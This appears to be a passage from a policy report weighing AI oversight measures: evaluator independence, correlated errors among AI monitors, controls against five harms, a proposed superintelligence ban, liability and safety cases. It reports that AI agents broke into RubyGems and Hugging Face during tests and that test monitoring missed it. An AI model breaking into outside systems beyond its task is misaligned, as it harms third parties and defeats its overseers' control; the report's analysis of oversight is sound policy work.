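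Independent sources of information exist. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, disclosed what OpenAI's agents had done at RubyGems, and AISI's general network monitoring detected what its test monitoring had missed. Bank records can show a payment that is missing from an agent's log.

The controls also depend on a small number of evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. If METR's methods miss a risk, both companies' assessments may miss it too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, asks each frontier company to use several evaluators and let them publish where their conclusions differ.

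Several evaluators may still think alike. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's twelve members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks, and that the same people appear on their boards and staff. These connections don't show that the evaluators make the same mistakes. Giving two of them the same model with planted faults would directly test whether they miss the same ones.

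Government buyers may also come to share tests. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 federal agencies were using GSA's USAi platform to try out AI tools by June 2026, and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The platform helps agencies that lack their own experts, but if all these agencies use the same tests, more than 40 could miss the same fault.

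AI models that check other models can miss the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. Using a rival company's model may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

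Those correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Forecasting also differs from spotting a dangerous action. Still, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those similar to itself. Both findings are reasons not to count a second AI monitor as a fully independent layer.

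### Five kinds of harm

The shared gaps matter more for some harms than for others. In the table, "testing" covers both regulatory sandboxes and test environments, and "partly" means the control works only in some cases or under favourable conditions. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured all four controls against the same harms.

| Risk | Testing | Monitoring and audits | Procurement terms | Inter-agency review |
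|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Detects, partly limits | Detects | Partly detects, limits | Partly detects |
| Gradual decline in performance | Neither | Detects, partly limits | Partly detects, limits | Partly detects |
| Misuse | Detects, partly limits | Partly detects, partly limits | Neither | Partly detects, partly limits |
| Agent accidents | Partly detects, partly limits | Detects, partly limits | Limits | Neither |
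| Severe irreversible harm | Partly detects, partly limits | Partly detects | Partly limits | Partly detects, partly limits |

The controls work best against biased decisions and gradual decline in a system's performance. Both appear as patterns across many ordinary cases, so an auditor has plenty of data and a buyer can suspend the system before most of the harm has happened. GAO calls the gradual decline "model drift" and warns that agencies risk it when they accept a vendor's AI without setting their own terms.

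Only procurement terms have entries marked "limits" rather than "partly limits", because a buyer can cap an agent's spending or cut off its access. But these terms cover only that buyer's use, so they do nothing about misuse elsewhere.

Severe irreversible harm is the only risk in the table that no control fully detects or fully limits. Ordinary tests miss rare failures, an audit may come months late, and a refund cannot remedy a death. The table also omits some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* compared the risks that different rules cover and found that the California and New York frontier laws do not cover emotional dependence.

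### The case for flexible controls

Some people think controls on finished systems are enough, and that requiring approval first would delay useful products. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, responded to a proposed ban on superintelligence by saying that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026).

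If a new diagnostic model would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month wait for approval would lead to 5,000 preventable deaths. Measured by expected deaths, the wait would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than half a percentage point. Much of the disagreement is about whether approval would reduce the risk by that much, and nobody has good data on this.

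Approval could also favour large firms. If it cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. However, a size threshold can exempt small firms, and flexible controls don't automatically treat small and large firms equally. In the voluntary US review, for example, mainly large developers saw the rules.

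The argument for flexibility is strong for bias and gradual decline in performance, because a government can often learn about these only by watching a system in use, and it can pay a wrongly refused grant later. The argument is much weaker for severe, irreversible harm, because a disaster may be the first clear evidence of a fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that the US began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine killed over 100 people in 1937.

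### Limits before training or release

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want binding limits first. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

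The bill would also pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, until a new federal department has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). They would also need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress.

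A limit on training could prevent accidents that approval before release would miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The sponsors of the proposed ban cited the break-in in their announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would do little about biased decisions. Training a hiring tool that scores job applications can take far less computing than the threshold, so a company could train a badly biased one during the pause. The bill would only partly address misuse, because criminals could use foreign models. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but those would need other governments to cooperate.

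Part of the bill would still depend on testing finished systems. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance, but it often has to test a model to learn what it can do. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill prohibits developing or possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. A developer that tested thoroughly could discover that it already possessed a banned system. The law could therefore discourage the tests it relies on, unless it protected developers who promptly reported such a discovery.

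Reason's main objection is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is a serious drawback for ordinary products, but any rule meant to prevent an irreversible first disaster has to work this way. A better objection is that the banned traits are too broad. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so their bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

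Other proposals rely more on outside assessment. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would establish CAISI in law and define a category of independent verification organisations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Evaluation and verification do little to limit risk unless a bad result has consequences.

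### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm but lets it decide how to prevent that harm. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, as summarised by Sen. Blackburn's office, would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, which would give companies a reason to act before harm occurs.

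Liability suits accidents with an identifiable victim and a cost that a court can calculate. But a duty that covers only users would exclude Hugging Face, which was not a user of the agents that broke into it, and job applicants, who are not the users of a recruiter's software. A lawsuit may also cost applicants who suspect bias more than they could win, unless many of them sue together. If a system declines gradually, claimants would have to show when it became unreliable, so liability works better if a contract or law already ensures that logs are available.

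Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent very large harms because the company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $20 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion but the company's expected payment is at most $20 million. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

### Mandatory safety cases

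A law could instead require a developer to write a safety case and get an independent reviewer to accept it before a risky training run or release. The developer would have to show why the system is safe enough, whereas under most after-the-fact controls somebody else has to find the fault. This could help most with agent accidents and severe harm, because the developer would have to explain, before an agent starts work, how it would be contained and stopped.

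Safety cases are less suitable for the other rows of the table. A full safety case for a small company's hiring tool might cost more than the tool, and a well-designed bias test would reveal more. For gradual decline, the developer would have to keep updating the case as conditions changed. For misuse, the developer has to predict what attackers will try, and attackers can change their methods after reading about the safeguards.

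Aviation combines several of these approaches. Regulators approve aircraft designs in advance, companies must report incidents, and some failures can lead to criminal liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* nevertheless blames the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An AI safety case could fail the same way if the reviewer could check it only against the developer's records.
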